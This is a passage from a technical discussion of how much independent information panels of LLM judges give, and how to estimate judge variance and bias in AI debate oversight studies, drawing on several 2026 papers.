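All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

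Human judges also share mistakes, though to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew these labels from the pooled human answers, so the estimate leaves out the habits of individual people.

Choosing models from different companies helps by an uncertain amount. In Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. The gap was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, where the averages were 0.53 and 0.34. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about 2.6 effective votes, close to the number from Kohli's nine models, yet the panel beat every individual judge. A low number of effective votes therefore doesn't determine whether a panel will beat its best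 member.

The number of effective votes also depends on the panel's purpose. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected 96,000 verdicts from 32 models on the same three kinds of task. They compared the models with both the full distribution of 100 human labels and the most common label.

| What the panel's size measures | Size of a 32-model panel on the three tasks |
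| --- | --- |
| Independent votes on the most common label | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| People needed to estimate the human distribution equally well | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| People whose answers would deviate from it in equally varied ways | 4.2 to 6.5 |

If an item's human labels split 60, 30 and 10%, the first measure counts either minority label as the same error, while the other two distinguish between them. On the second measure, Li and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

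These figures describe how much information a panel's vote gives about one item. They are not the effective number of judges defined earlier, which would be nine for Kohli's panel. Oversight studies usually measure judges' average accuracy over many items. There, the mistakes that models share appear as variation between questions, and using more questions reduces its effect on the average.

### A model's habits across questions

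Kohli's published error rates allow a rough calculation of how much each source matters for average accuracy. The nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, their accuracies have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which gives a ρ within each model of about 0.002. This is nearly 200 times smaller than the correlation between models on the same item.

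| Source | Share of the variance of one verdict | Share of the variance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between models | 0.2% | 33% |
| Differences between items | 39% | 57% |
| Everything else | 61% | 10% |

The tiny differences between models account for a third of the uncertainty because each model judged 1,000 items, while only nine models judged each item. The standard error of the average is about 1.2 points, compared with a naive estimate of 0.5. It would fall to 0.8 with ten times as many items, and only to 0.7 with unlimited items. These figures treat the nine models as a random sample and, as with human judges, leave out any weakness the models all share.

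Models can differ much more when they give scores instead of choosing an answer. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had three models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench ten times each, and had five judge models score every answer from 1 to 10. For n questions, m answers per question and K judges chosen from a pool of K_tot, the variance of a model's average score is

σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

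Here σ_α² is the variance between questions, σ_β² the variance between answers to the same question, σ_ε² the residual variance and σ_γ² the variance in leniency between judges. The last term contains neither n nor m, so adding questions or answers cannot reduce it. With one judge and one answer per question, it made up more than 94% of the variance for all three models. The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself first, although the other judges collectively rated it the weakest of the three.

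Zhu and colleagues use this formula to decide how to allocate a fixed number of judge calls. Suppose a team has five calls per question. It could have all five judges score one answer, which cancels out their differences in leniency but leaves the result dependent on a single answer. It could instead generate five answers and give each to a randomly chosen judge, which averages over answers but may by chance pick lenient judges too often. The best option is to generate five answers and give each to a different judge in rotation. In the experiment, rotating judges reduced the variance by roughly 30 to 35% compared with choosing them at random. An oversight team could do the same by generating several debates on each question and rotating the judge models among them.

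Rotation completely removes the effect of differences in leniency only if the claim is about the average of those five judges. Whether to treat judges as fixed or random depends on which judges the claim is about. Zhu and colleagues treat them as fixed because their tendencies are persistent, but a human judge's skill is persistent too. With 80 questions and one rotated judge per question, the standard error of Qwen's average score is about 0.20 points for a claim about those five judges and about 0.53 for a claim about other models like them.

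Asking judges to choose between two options may reduce this problem. When Anand's judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, the variation between judges' ratings of the same systems almost disappeared, and the limit on a single judge's reliability rose to about 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. Debate judges also choose between two answers, but an oversight study compares protocols, not systems. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a debate can still vary widely between models that all make the same kind of choice.

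### When one named model will be the judge

A laboratory that plans to use GPT-5.2 to judge all its debates could reply that it doesn't need to know about AI judges in general. GPT-5.2 is then a fixed judge, and the other seven models in the study by Carro and colleagues are irrelevant. Only the questions need to be a sample, and adding more of them can make the estimate as precise as the laboratory wants. Lin similarly advises that studies with very few models generalise to a defined population of questions instead of to other models.

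This argument is stronger for AI models than for people, because a laboratory can use one model for every debate. It also means that even the smallest studies are useful, since testing a single model can give a precise answer about that model.

The laboratory must keep using the same model, though. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. A laboratory that runs its own copy can avoid these updates, but it will probably want a better judge eventually, and the old judge's results don't show how accurate the new one will be.

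Testing both judges on the same material can measure the difference. *GIM* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI models, estimates how lenient each of five judge models is and subtracts that amount from that judge's scores. Before the correction, changing the judge could shift a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 logits. After it, the remaining bias was at most 0.06. The correction makes those five judges interchangeable, but a sixth would need its own test. A debate study would also have to check whether debate's advantage over consultancy is the same for the new judge, because subtracting a constant can't correct for a protocol that helps one judge and harms another.

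The questions also have to represent the ones the judge will face. Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions, so a laboratory with different questions or debaters would still need to test GPT-5.2 on them.
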